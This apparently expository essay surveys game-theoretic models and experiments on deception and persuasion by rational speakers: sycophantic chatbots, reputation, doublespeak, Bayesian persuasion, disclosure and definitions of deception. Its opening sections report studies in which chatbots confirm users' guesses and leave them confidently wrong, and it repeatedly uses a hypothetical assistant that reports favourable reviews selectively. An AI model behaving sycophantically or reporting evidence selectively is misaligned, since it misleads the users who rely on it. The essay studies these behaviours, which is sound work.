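Batista and Griffiths model a user who is looking for a pattern in the world. She forms a hypothesis, tells the chatbot, and asks for more evidence. An unbiased chatbot would give her examples from the real world, and she would gradually find the truth. A sycophantic one gives her examples typical of a world in which her hypothesis is correct. She doesn't know this, so each example makes her more confident in her hypothesis.

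The average belief in each hypothesis across many such users does not change. If users initially give the true hypothesis a probability of 20%, about 20% of them end up convinced of the truth and the rest of something false. This complicates the test that identified the credulous user in the two-review example, because this user's posteriors average to her prior even though her speaker model is wrong. Overall, the examples she gets are exactly as varied as she expected. She could detect the sycophancy only by noticing that the examples depend on what she has just said.

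Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with 557 people, who had three rounds to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people guess something narrower, such as numbers rising by two. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave participants further sequences. When it drew these from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. Only 8.4% found it when the researchers told the chatbot to confirm each participant's guess, and 5.9% found it when the chatbot had no instruction about which sequences to offer. The uninstructed chatbot also raised participants' confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic one.

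The low rate for the uninstructed chatbot need not be due to a wish to please. A chatbot that continues 2-4-6 with 8-10-12 may be offering the most obvious next example. Either way, the user learns little from evidence that her own hypothesis already predicted. Sequences chosen to refute the participant's guess led 14.1% of participants to the rule, which was not significantly more than the 8.4% for confirming sequences.

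Konigsberg extends the model of Chandra and colleagues to a third person, who talks to the user after the user's conversations with the bot and assumes the user is an ordinary honest informant. His simulations reproduce the original pattern with 50 rounds instead of 100. At a π of 0.8, 44.5% of naive users became deluded, while fewer than 0.2% of informed users did at any value of π. Yet informed users seemed to pass on nearly as much harm. The third person's average belief in the truth was lower than it would have been with an impartial bot, by 9.8 percentage points after talking to a naive user and 9.4 points after talking to an informed one.

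The third person in Konigsberg's model never discounts what anyone says, so the result cannot arise for the reason he gives, which is that informed users hold moderate beliefs that sound reasonable and are therefore harder to discount. The averages suggest a simpler explanation. Some naive users are sure of the truth and others are sure of the falsehood, while informed users stay near 50%. On average, both groups' reports are nearly useless to the third person, and Konigsberg's measure compares them with reports from users who had learned the truth from an impartial bot. The third person loses out mostly because the informed user never learned the truth and so cannot pass it on. When the bot was factual, an informed user could still learn, and the loss to the third person was too small to detect.

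Other researchers have extended the subject from single conversations to networks. For example, *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) uses methods from physics to analyse tipping points in AI sycophancy.

### Speakers who build a reputation

The sycophantic bot follows a fixed rule regardless of what the user thinks of it, but a strategic speaker who expects to be judged on its record has a reason to behave well for a while. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models a listener who is unsure of a speaker's motives and must decide whether to trust the speaker based only on what the speaker does. The speaker becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and Sobel works out when the speaker benefits from exploiting that reputation.

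In a simplified example, a hostile adviser gains whatever his client loses and loses whatever she gains. She follows his advice until she catches him in a lie, then ignores him from then on. He advises her on a matter worth £10 today and another worth £100 next month. If he lies today, he gains £10 and nothing afterwards. If he tells the truth today, he loses £10 but can gain £100 by lying next month, for a total of £90. He therefore does better by being honest today whenever next month's matter is worth more than twice today's.

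A client who understands this learns nothing about his motives from his honesty on small matters, because a friend and a hostile speaker would both have been honest. If she was 90% sure at the start that he was a friend, she is still 90% sure after ten accurate tips on minor matters. A track record is evidence of good intentions only if it includes occasions when a hostile speaker would have lied. In models of this kind, as Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise them, the speaker typically builds trust first and then exploits it, which destroys the trust.

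Sobel assumed that a friendly adviser tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that a concern for reputation can make even a friendly adviser lie. Suppose an investor thinks her financial adviser is equally likely to be friendly or a crook who recommends a risky asset whatever he knows. A friendly adviser has information that is right 75% of the time. If he reports it truthfully, recommending the asset lowers the investor's confidence that he is friendly from 50% to 43% even when the asset does well, because a crook was certain to recommend it and a friendly adviser was not. If the asset does badly, her confidence falls to 20%. Advising against the asset would raise it to 100%.

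An honest adviser who wants the investor to listen to him in future is therefore tempted to advise against the asset even when he thinks she should buy it. If he cares enough about his future influence, there is no equilibrium in which his advice conveys any information. Vigilance does harm here that it doesn't do when the speaker's behaviour is fixed, because the investor's suspicion of crooks makes honest advisers less honest. Morris also identifies two benefits. Crooks give less biased advice while they have a reputation to protect, and the investor may find out which kind of adviser she has. Either the harm or the benefits can be greater, depending on the circumstances.

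In the laboratory experiment reported in *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), reputation did more good than harm. Groups of five investors played 20 rounds with one adviser, who knew more than they did about an investment's quality and earned more if everybody invested, even in some cases where the investors were bound to lose. Advisers often chose not to recommend such investments. Those whose advice turned out badly had less influence afterwards, including with a new group that knew their history. Investors earned less with automated advisers that recommended investing whenever it benefited the adviser. These automated advisers earned no more than the human ones, so the human advisers' restraint did not reduce their earnings overall.

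### Doublespeak

In reputation models, the listener usually finds out afterwards whether the advice was right. In practice, often nobody finds out, and the listener has only the messages to go on. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) shows that a rational listener may then never learn the truth, however many messages she receives.

In Cheng and Hsiaw's example, a speaker gets a long series of private signals about whether a state is 0 or 1 and sends a message after each one. Each signal is right 75% of the time. An honest speaker reports every signal unchanged, while a malevolent speaker, who wants listeners to do the wrong thing, reverses every signal. If 75% of the messages are "1", either the state is 1 and the speaker is honest, or the state is 0 and the speaker is malevolent. Further messages only confirm the 75% and don't help listeners tell the two cases apart. Cheng and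 Hsiaw call this a mirroring equilibrium.

Two rational listeners can hear the same endless stream of messages and still disagree, because what they end up believing depends on what they believed at the start. A listener who was 80% sure that the speaker was honest and had no view about the state ends up 80% sure that the state is 1. Another who trusted the speaker just as much but gave state 1 only a 10% chance ends up 31% sure.

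In the second form, a mimicking equilibrium, the speaker wants listeners to believe the state is 1 whether or not it is. The speaker ignores its signals and sends random messages, 75% of them "1", just as an honest speaker would if the state were 1. A listener who starts out 50% confident that the state is 1 and 80% confident that the speaker is honest ends up 83% confident that the state is 1. Sending "1" every time would work less well, because an honest speaker's messages would not all be "1".

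Cheng and Hsiaw prove that listeners are certain to learn the state only if no type of speaker sends pure noise and no type's long-run messages in one state match another type's in the other state. When listeners are unsure whether the speaker shares their interests, there is always an equilibrium that violates this condition. Letting listeners pay to check the facts does not remove that equilibrium, because only some of them check. If speakers care enough about seeming honest, they may give up doublespeak, but listeners can then get either more information or none.

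These equilibria don't violate the ceiling of 1 in 99. Suppose a listener has no view about the state and is 99.5% sure that the speaker is honest. If the speaker is a malevolent mirror, she is certain to end up 99.5% confident of a falsehood. But by her own prior, she had only a 0.5% chance of meeting such a speaker, which is below the ceiling. The ceiling doesn't limit the risk for a listener who has already met a malevolent speaker. It also fails if malevolent speakers are more common than she thinks. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and Hsiaw (2022) found that listeners can then do worse than if they had ignored every message.

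The speakers in these examples send false messages, but a speaker can cause the same confusion with true ones. Suppose that a selective assistant sees two reviews of a product and, when one is favourable and the other unfavourable, reports the favourable one eleven times in twelve instead of always. If the product is bad, 60% of its reports will be favourable in the long run, the same share as from an impartial assistant describing a good product. A user who considers only these two possibilities, a selective assistant with a bad product and an impartial assistant with a good one, and gives them equal prior probabilities will stay at 0.5 however many reports arrive. The user needs other evidence, such as the reviews that the assistant left out. Seeing both reviews in about ten mixed pairs would usually be enough, because an impartial assistant would have reported the favourable one only about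 half the time.

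## Whether a speaker known to be strategic can deceive a rational listener

The listeners in the last section were unsure what kind of speaker they faced. Suppose instead that the listener knows exactly how the speaker chooses its words, as the vigilant user does in the two-review example. Whether the speaker can still deceive her depends on what "deceive" means. The speaker cannot make her wrong on average, but on a particular occasion it can leave her further from the truth than she was before it spoke. It can also leave her knowing less than it could have told her. Much of the disagreement about whether fully rational people can deceive each other comes from using "deceive" in these different senses.

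### Two averages

The first result is the one that exposed the credulous user's error in the two-review example: if a listener's speaker model is correct, her posteriors average out to her prior. To derive it, write P(u) for the overall probability of hearing utterance u, and let Σ sum over all utterances:

Average posterior of s = Σ P(u) × P(s | u) = Σ P(s and u) = P(s)

Each term is the probability that s is the true state and the speaker says u. Summing over every possible utterance gives the probability of s. The derivation doesn't depend on the speaker's aims, so the result holds for any strategy the listener knows. If the listener could predict that a conversation would make her more optimistic, she should already be more optimistic.

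This average runs over good and bad products alike, which is little comfort to someone looking at a bad one. The second result fixes the true state. If s is true, the probability that the listener gives to s will on average be at least as high as her prior:

Average posterior of s when s is true = Σ P(u | s) × P(s | u) = P(s) × Σ P(u | s)² / P(u)

The last step uses Bayes' rule to replace P(s | u). To see that the final sum is at least 1, let r(u) = P(u | s) / P(u), which is how many times more likely the utterance is in the true state than overall. The sum is the average of r², weighted by P(u). The average of r with the same weights is 1, and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The sum equals 1 only if the speaker's words carry no information about s.

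Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, give a more intuitive reason. Suppose an utterance raises the listener's belief in a state from 0.50 to 0.75, a factor of 1.5. By Bayes' rule, she hears that utterance 1.5 times as often when the state is true as she does overall. Utterances that favour the truth are therefore more common than she expects, and those that count against it are rarer.

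The table checks this for a bad product and a selective assistant.

| Assistant's report | Probability if the product is bad | Vigilant user's belief in "good" | Vigilant user's belief in "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.64 | 0.568 | 0.432 |
| Unfavourable | 0.36 | 0.308 | 0.692 |
| Average | | 0.474 | 0.526 |

On average, the user's belief moves from 0.50 to 0.474, towards the truth. The assistant gives a favourable report 64% of the time, and the belief then moves away from the truth, to 0.568. The average still moves towards the truth because these moves are smaller than the ones in the right direction. An impartial assistant would have moved the average to 0.480, so by this measure a user who knows about the selection does slightly better with the selective assistant.

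Evidence can point the wrong way even more often than this when there is no speaker. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, describe a woman who thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded. A loaded die shows five 20% of the time instead of one time in six. If the die is loaded, 80% of single throws will show some other number and lower her belief that it is loaded to 9.6%. The other 20% will raise it to 11.8%, and the average is 10.06%, just above her starting belief. Francetich and Kreps asked many economists and statisticians whether they knew the general result, and none did, although the statistician I. J. Good had published a stronger version in 1965 and credited it to Alan Turing.

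The result applies only to the listener's belief in the exact true state, and Hart and Rinott warn that belief in a vaguer true statement can fall on average. Their example can be applied to a product that may be bad, adequate or excellent, each with probability 1/3. The chance of a favourable review is 3/8 if the product is bad, 1/2 if it is adequate and 3/4 if it is excellent. If the product is adequate, an honest review changes the reader's beliefs as follows.

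| Reader's belief | Before | After a favourable review | After an unfavourable review | Average if the product is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 33.3% | 30.8% | 36.4% | 33.6% |
| Bad | 33.3% | 23.1% | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| At least adequate | 66.7% | 76.9% | 54.5% | 65.7% |

On average, the reader's belief in the exact truth rises, as it must, but she also becomes more inclined to think the product is bad and less inclined to think it is at least adequate. It is at least adequate, and that may be all she needs to know. A rival seller who knew that the product was adequate could therefore expect to gain from showing her an honest review. In a second paper, also called *Posterior Probabilities*, Hart and Rinott (2022) show that as evidence accumulates, average belief in a falsehood can rise and fall many times, even when the evidence is ordinary coin tosses, although it eventually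 approaches zero.

### Persuading a judge who knows the strategy

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a speaker can gain a great deal from persuasion even when it cannot shift a listener's average belief. In the paper's main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants to reach the correct verdict. Both start with a 0.3 probability of guilt. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows which investigation he chose and why.

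With no investigation she would acquit everybody, because innocence is more likely. With a perfect investigation she would convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always gives the result "guilty" for a guilty defendant and also gives it for three innocent defendants in seven. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants | Judge's belief in guilt | Verdict |
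|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | Convict |
| "Innocent" | 0 | 40 | 0 | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that only 30% are guilty. When she thinks a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, she is indifferent between the verdicts, and by assumption she then chooses the one the prosecutor prefers. He could make her prefer to convict by using a test that implicates slightly fewer innocent people, and he would lose very few convictions.

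Both averaging results hold. Her beliefs average 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is her prior. If the defendant is innocent, her belief in guilt averages 3/7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.21, which is closer to the truth than her prior. The first result also explains why the prosecutor can't get a conviction more than 60% of the time. Every conviction requires a belief of at least 0.5, and if she held such a belief more than 60% of the time, her average would exceed 0.3.

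The prosecutor gains because the judge switches abruptly from acquitting to convicting when her belief in guilt reaches 0.5. His investigation makes her just sure enough to convict, and when she acquits, she is certain that the defendant is innocent. If she instead imposed a fine in proportion to her belief in guilt, the average fine would be the same whatever investigation he ran. The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation, since she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, as she would by acquitting everyone.

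A seller can use a buyer's threshold in the same way. Suppose the vigilant user in the two-review example buys the product only if the probability that it is good is at least 0.55. A favourable report from the selective assistant raises that probability to 0.568, so they buy 74% of the time. They would buy 50% of the time with an impartial assistant, and 26% of the time if they could see both reviews, because they would then buy only when both were favourable. The selective assistant therefore makes more sales, even though the user understands its policy perfectly. But if the user's threshold were 0.58, the selective assistant would sell nothing, while the impartial assistant would still sell half the time.

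### What happens without commitment

The prosecutor's success depends on commitment, meaning that he has to fix the investigation in advance and cannot alter or hide the result. If he could look at the result privately and then say whatever he liked, he would say "guilty" every time, so the judge would learn nothing and acquit everyone. Having to report the result honestly therefore raises his conviction rate from zero to 60%.

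Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that some real speakers are bound in roughly this way. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling patients, and a school may adopt a grading scale that gives good and excellent students the same grade. Even when speakers cannot commit, the model gives an upper limit on what they can gain from persuasion through any form of communication. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines intermediate cases, such as a central bank that usually follows its announced reporting rules but sometimes releases whatever message a politician wants.

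Cheap talk, as in the older model behind the analyst example, is the other extreme. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in equilibrium a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's divides the possible states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. For example, an estate agent might describe a flat whose condition is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The buyer wants an accurate estimate, and the agent wants the buyer's estimate to be 10 points too high. Each loses the square of the gap between the buyer's estimate and the one they want.

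The agent cannot credibly report the exact number. If the buyer believed it, the agent would add 10, and the buyer would then stop believing it. But she can still inform the buyer with two vague messages, "poor" for flats below 30 and "decent" for the rest. The buyer estimates 15 after "poor" and 65 after "decent", the averages of the two groups. An agent whose flat is exactly 30 would like the estimate to be 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so she does not mind which message she sends. With a worse flat she prefers "poor", and with a better one she prefers "decent", so she has no reason to change her messages and the buyer has no reason to change the estimates.

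The further apart the agent's and buyer's interests are, the less she can convey. She could use three intervals if she wanted the estimate to be only 5 points too high, but she could not convey anything if she wanted it to be 25 or more points too high. There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the agent's words are unrelated to the flat and the buyer ignores them.

The agent's bias makes the buyer's estimates less precise but no higher on average, and the loss of precision hurts the agent too. Her average loss is 408 with the two vague messages, but would be 100 if she could commit to telling the exact truth.

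### When listeners can check the claims

Many speakers can hide evidence but not invent it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this situation in 1981 and found that a vigilant listener may be able to make the speaker reveal all the evidence by distrusting silence.

Suppose a restaurant has a hygiene certificate with a score from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The owner may display it or hide it, and wants customers to think the score is as high as possible. If no restaurant displayed its certificate, customers would expect a score of 3, so restaurants with a 4 or 5 would do better to display theirs. A missing certificate would then mean a score of 1, 2 or 3, averaging 2, so restaurants with a 3 would display theirs too. That leaves the 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so the 2s would also display theirs. In the end only the 1s hide their certificates, and customers know that a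 missing certificate means a score of 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

Unravelling would also defeat the selective assistant if it could quote both reviews and the user knew this. An assistant with two favourable reviews would quote both, so quoting only one would reveal that the other was unfavourable, and the user's belief would stay at 0.5. The selection matters in the example because the assistant reports only one review whatever it has found. According to Kamenica and Gentzkow, a prosecutor who could withhold results but not fake them would get the same outcomes as one who had to report everything, as long as the judge knew which investigation he ran.

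Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, describe two standard reasons why unravelling may stop. One is that the listener may not know whether the speaker has any evidence. If inspectors have visited only half of the restaurants, and the others cannot prove that they were never inspected, restaurants that scored 1 or 2 can hide among the uninspected ones. Customers will then read a missing certificate as a score of about 2.57, which overrates the restaurants that are hiding and underrates the uninspected ones, whose average is 3. These errors cancel across all the restaurants without certificates, but a customer who eats at one that scored 1 is still badly misinformed.

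The other reason is that disclosure may be costly. If displaying a certificate cost as much as 1.2 points of reputation are worth, a restaurant with a score of 2 would hide its certificate, because proving that its score was not 1 would raise its reputation by at most 1 point.

Adding a second speaker does not always help the listener. Kartik, Lee and Suen prove a more general result related to the second averaging result: someone who disagrees with a listener expects further evidence to bring the listener's belief closer to his own. When disclosing evidence costs money, a speaker who stays silent may look worse than he is. If he expects someone else's evidence to correct this impression, he has less reason to pay for disclosure himself. The listener can then be worse off with two speakers than with one, even if the speakers have opposed biases. If hiding evidence costs money instead, the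 effect is reversed and each speaker discloses more.

### Sobel's definitions

These examples show what a rational listener can end up believing, but not which of the speakers deceived her. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines lying, deception and damage separately. A lie is a statement whose accepted meaning the speaker believes to be false, regardless of how anyone interprets it. Deception depends on what the listener believes after hearing the message, and damage depends on what she then does.

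A message m is deceptive, in Sobel's sense, if the speaker could have sent another message n that would have left the listener's beliefs closer to the truth. He defines "closer" with a formula:

Beliefs after m = p × (beliefs after n) + (1 − p) × (beliefs that rule out the truth)

The number p is at least 0 and less than 1, so sending m instead of n has the same effect as mixing the beliefs that n would have produced with completely wrong ones. If there are only two possible states, this just means that the true one has a lower probability after m than it would have had after n.

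His simplest example has two states, 0 and 1, and two messages, A, which means "the state is 0", and B, which means "the state is 1". The speaker always sends B in state 1, but in state 0 chooses between A and B at random. Suppose the states are equally likely and the speaker in state 0 sends each message half the time. A listener who knows this is certain of state 0 after hearing A. After hearing B, she gives state 1 a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 2/3, which is correct given what she knows. But if the state is 0 and the speaker sends B, the speaker has lied to her and also deceived her, because she gives the true state a probability of only 1/3, when A would have made her certain of it.

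One of Sobel's applications, taken from work by Kristóf Madarász, shows why a speaker might behave this way. A person earns money by reporting good news but pays a larger penalty if the listener audits the report and finds it false. If she always lied, the listener would audit too often for lying to be profitable, but if she never lied, the listener wouldn't audit and she could lie safely. In equilibrium she reports good news truthfully and sometimes lies about bad news.

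Lies do not always deceive. If every letter of recommendation exaggerates by the same amount and every reader knows it, readers can work out exactly how good each candidate is. Sobel mentions the word "puffery" for such lies. A speaker can also deceive without lying, by telling only part of the truth when he could have told all of it. In Sobel's earlier model of credibility, a hostile adviser can tell the truth on small matters so that the client will wrongly think him a friend.

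A speaker cannot deceive a listener who ignores it, because her beliefs would have been the same whatever it said, so no other message would have brought them closer to the truth. Sobel considers this essential to any definition of deception, and also requires that a speaker always have some way to avoid deceiving. The second requirement is partly why he compares a message with the speaker's other options and not with the listener's prior. If a listener has mistaken ideas about the speaker, every possible message might move her beliefs away from the truth, and it would be odd to call them all deceptive. Comparing with the prior would also excuse a seller who shows a buyer only one of two damaging inspection reports, because the buyer knows more than before, even though the seller could have told her more.

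The estate agent's messages show that a message can be damaging without being deceptive. Suppose the flat's condition is 35. The agent calls it "decent" and the buyer estimates 65, 30 points too high. If the agent had said "poor", the buyer would have estimated 15, only 20 points too low. "Decent" is damaging because the buyer would have made a better decision after hearing "poor". It is not deceptive by Sobel's definition, because "poor" would have convinced the buyer that the flat was below 30 and so ruled out the true value. This result is strange when the buyer cares only about getting close. Sobel acknowledges that his definition treats all false states alike, and suggests that another version could take account of how near they are to the truth.

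The definition also has a surprising consequence for the selective assistant. The assistant knows what the two reviews say but not whether the product is good, so the relevant truth is the content of the reviews. Suppose one is favourable and the other is not. After a favourable report, the vigilant user gives this mixed pair a probability of 0.65. After an unfavourable report, they would rule it out, concluding that both reviews were unfavourable. So if the assistant can report only one review, reporting the unfavourable one is deceptive and reporting the favourable one is not. If it can quote both, reporting only the favourable one is deceptive, because quoting both would give the user the whole truth.

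### Deception that everybody expects

The definition that Kartik and colleagues applied to the analyst is narrower because it requires a false belief, which they hold cannot occur in a traditional equilibrium. They say bluffing in poker is different because it exploits a belief that is imprecise but not incorrect. Suppose an opponent knows that one in three large bets is a bluff. If she sees a large bet and thinks there is a 1/3 chance it is a bluff, her belief is accurate even if she folds the better hand. But Sobel counts a successful bluff as deception, because the bluffer could have bet in a way that revealed more.

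Under both definitions, the analyst deceives the naive investors and not the sophisticated ones. The definitions differ only when a rational listener is left uncertain. The narrower one has the advantage that it matches a listener's legitimate complaint that she was wrong to believe what she did. But under it, a speaker can stop deceiving people simply by becoming notorious, even if they learn no more from the speaker than before. Sobel's definition avoids this problem but also covers harmless cases, such as a doctor who spares a patient painful details about a terminal illness.

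Biologists and philosophers have had a similar argument about animals. Some predatory fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. Fallis and Lewis (2017) note in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that the traditional definition of deception requires the deceiver to cause a false belief intentionally, which excludes much of the animal kingdom. Brian Skyrms proposed a definition that does not require intent. According to the online post *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, he counted a signal as misleading if it lowers the probability the receiver assigns to the true state or raises the probability of a false one, and as deceptive if the sender also benefits.

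The second half of that test is too broad. In the example of the adequate product, an honest unfavourable review raised the reader's belief in the truth from 33.3% to 36.4%, but it also raised her belief that the product was bad. The test would therefore count the review as misleading, even though it left her closer to the truth. Martínez, in *Deception as cooperation*, finds that theories like Skyrms's even classify some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

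A further difficulty arises once the prey have adapted. Suppose that 80% of the flashes a male sees come from females and 20% from predators, and that his behaviour is suited to those odds. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* points out that if females and predators flash in the same way, a flash does not favour either possibility. The male does not update in the wrong direction, so it is hard to say what false belief the predator has given him. The essay reports that Fallis and Lewis accept the conclusion, which follows from their formal definition, that the signal is not deceptive, while agreeing that it seems deceptive. In a later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they observe that the receiver of a mimic's signal learns something true, namely that the sender is either the real thing or a mimic, and they offer a new account of what signals mean on which mimicry does mislead him.

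### Did the prosecutor deceive the judge?

The investigation gives the result "guilty" for 30 innocent defendants. The judge knows how the investigation works, believes there is a 50% chance that each of these defendants is guilty, and convicts them.

| Meaning of "deceive" | Did the prosecutor deceive the judge? |
|---|---|
| Makes her wrong on average | No. Half of the defendants with this result are guilty, as she believes |
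| Leaves her with a belief that equilibrium excludes (Kartik and colleagues) | No. Her belief is imprecise but correct |
| Benefits by raising her belief in something false (Skyrms) | Yes. Her belief in guilt rose from 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Sends a message when another would have left her closer to the truth (Sobel) | It depends on what he knew and could have said |
| Leaves her knowing less than he could have arranged | Yes. A perfect investigation would have cleared the defendant |

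Sobel's definition assumes a speaker who knows the truth and then picks a message. This prosecutor doesn't know whether the defendant is innocent, and he has to report whatever the investigation finds, so when he reports "guilty" he is telling the judge everything he has learned. If he did anything wrong, it was earlier, when he chose an investigation that he knew would implicate three of every seven innocent defendants.

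Suppose he knows who is guilty and follows a rule for what to announce, like the school with its coarse grades. He says "guilty" about every guilty defendant and about three innocent ones in seven. The judge hears the same words with the same frequencies and reaches the same verdicts. But when he says "guilty" about someone he knows to be innocent, she puts the probability of guilt at 0.5, whereas "innocent" would have made her certain of the truth. By Sobel's definition this is deception, and if she takes "guilty" in its ordinary sense, it is also a lie.

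Fallis and Lewis's firefly is the closest parallel. An innocent defendant with a "guilty" result is like the mimic, and the judge learns only that the defendant is either guilty or one of these innocent people. Fallis and Lewis's later account of mimicry would presumably count this as misleading too, at least when the prosecutor knows the truth and benefits from the confusion.

Whether the prosecutor harms the judge also depends on the comparison. She gets 70 of 100 verdicts right, no fewer than if he had never investigated, so by that standard he does not harm her over many cases. But a perfect investigation would have let her get all 100 right. The 30 innocent people she convicts have a stronger complaint than she does, because she would have acquitted them all without the investigation.

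## How vigilant people are in experiments

The judge in the prosecutor example knows how the investigation works and calculates without error. Listeners in experiments have to notice that a speaker may be working against them and decide how much they can still learn from what the speaker says. They often don't notice unless someone warns them. Once warned, they correct fairly well for a speaker who is pushing them in a known direction, but much less well for one who just wants them to be wrong.

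### The rectangle game

Several experiments use a guessing game in which an informant knows where a hidden rectangle lies. The informant marks points as inside or outside the rectangle, and the learner then draws a guess. A helpful informant will mark opposite corners, because two such points fix the whole rectangle. A learner who expects help should therefore draw the smallest rectangle that fits the clues. An informant can mislead this learner without lying by marking two points near the middle of a large rectangle, which will lead the learner to draw one that is much too small.

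In *To catch a liar*, Montague, Navarro and colleagues (2011) let informants lie as well. They analysed 52 pairs of students. The learners played investigators looking for buried money in 20 fields. In each field, they had five chances to gather evidence, and could use each one either to ask the informant for a hint or to dig at a spot they chose, which always revealed the truth. Half of the informants scored points when the learner did well, and half when the learner did badly. The researchers warned learners that their informant could be of either kind.

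Hostile informants lied in 41% of their hints, compared with 7% for helpful ones, and many of their true hints were useless points far outside the rectangle. Learners noticed a difference, giving hostile informants an average rating of 9.5 and helpful ones 16.6 on a scale from 1 (extremely deceptive) to 21 (extremely helpful). But 9.5 is only slightly below the neutral point of 11, and learners drew less accurate rectangles when the informant was hostile.

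A learner could check a hint by digging in the same place. Learners did this for 29% of hints from hostile informants and 28% from helpful ones, and 19 of the 52 learners never checked. This is weak evidence of credulity, though it surprised Montague and colleagues, because checking used up one of the five chances and digging somewhere new gave equally certain information about that spot. Learners asked for hints on only about a fifth of their chances, and those who thought their informant deceptive asked for fewer. Many learners may have protected themselves by finding things out on their own.

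In *Inferring the truth from deception*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2023) allowed neither lying nor digging. They gave every group the same clues in the rounds they analysed, so any difference between groups had to come from what people thought of the informant. In two experiments with about 800 people each, half of the participants read about Ellie, a student who was providing the clues. Depending on the group, Ellie wanted to help, was labelling points that a computer had picked at random, or wanted the participant to fail. In the last case, she either knew that the participant knew her aim or thought that the participant trusted her. The other half saw the clues without any story. At the end, everyone said whether the clues had been helpful, random, misleading or uninformative.

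| Source of the clues | Correct if told the aim (experiments 1, 2) | Correct if not told (experiments 1, 2) | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 82%, 94% | 46%, 76% | 25% |
| Random | 64%, 51% | 30%, 30% | 25% |
| Unhelpful, expects distrust | 89%, 82% | 47%, 47% | 50% |
| Unhelpful, expects trust | 83%, 81% | 5%, 3% | 50% |

The guessing rate is 50% in the last two rows because the researchers accepted either "misleading" or "uninformative" as a correct answer there. Participants who had read that Ellie was unhelpful mostly said so, which required only that they remember and believe the story. Those who had to judge from the clues alone did no better than chance when the informant expected distrust, and were wrong at least 95% of the time when the informant expected trust. An informant who expects trust picks points that look like a helpful person's clues to a different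 rectangle, so successful deception should produce these errors.

Knowing that the informant had bad intentions did not help participants much either. In the model Alister and colleagues use, a learner who distrusts the informant should usually draw one of the largest rectangles that fit, because an unhelpful informant avoids marking the true corners. In the first experiment, participants with an unhelpful informant still drew small rectangles, much as if the clues were helpful. In the second, the researchers showed participants the true rectangle after every other round. These participants drew somewhat larger rectangles, but they responded like someone who thinks the clues are random. Many said they hadn't known how to interpret the clues and had guessed.

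These participants were no longer credulous, because they stopped assuming that the informant had marked the corners. But they were not vigilant either, because they did not work out what an unhelpful informant would mark instead. The gap between participants and the model may be somewhat exaggerated, since the model assigns every rectangle the same prior probability. Participants who thought very large rectangles were rare had a good reason not to draw one.

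In *Practicing deception does not make you better at handling it* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2024), participants still struggled to learn the unhelpful informants' strategies after trying to deceive somebody themselves. In the Stick Contest, everyone imagined being a contestant before acting as the judge. If practice alone doesn't teach people to discount, the judges may have succeeded there more because the contest was simple, with each contestant openly arguing for "longer" or "shorter".

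### When a warning is enough

In some games a listener only has to stop assuming the speaker is helpful. In *What lies behind the data?*, Ransom (2019) showed 98 people sets of four treasure maps, only one of which was genuine. A "pirate" had revealed a few places where there really was treasure, and the participant had to pick the genuine map. Participants sometimes believed the pirate was a teammate and sometimes believed he was an opponent trying to hide the answer.

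In a simplified case, there are two equally likely maps. The small map marks three squares as containing treasure, and the large map marks the same three and six more. The pirate reveals two squares, both from the shared three. If he picked each of them at random, the probability of this is 1 if the small map is genuine and 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 if the large one is, so the listener should give the small map a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/9) = 0.9. But an opponent hiding the large map would choose shared squares on purpose, and one with the small map has no others to choose from. His choice then gives no evidence about which map is genuine, so the listener should stay at 0.5, as a literal listener would.

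Participants responded much as they should according to this calculation. When the revealed squares misleadingly resembled a smaller, false map, most people who thought a teammate had chosen the squares picked that map. Among people who thought an opponent had chosen them, the ratio of false-map choices to true-map choices was about a fifth as high. This second group seemed to pick at random from the maps the evidence had not ruled out. Of the four models that Ransom first compared, the one that used evidence only to rule maps out matched their choices best. Its typical error was 0.07, compared with 0.11 to 0.15 for the models that inferred more from the evidence.

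The average combines two groups of participants. Some almost always fell for the misleading evidence from a teammate but became cautious with an opponent. Others were cautious with both, so the warning made little difference to them. Ransom divided the participants this way after looking at the data, so the division needs confirming. But it suggests that one speaker can face credulous and cautious listeners at the same time, as the analyst does in Kartik and colleagues' model.

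### What deceivers expect of their listeners

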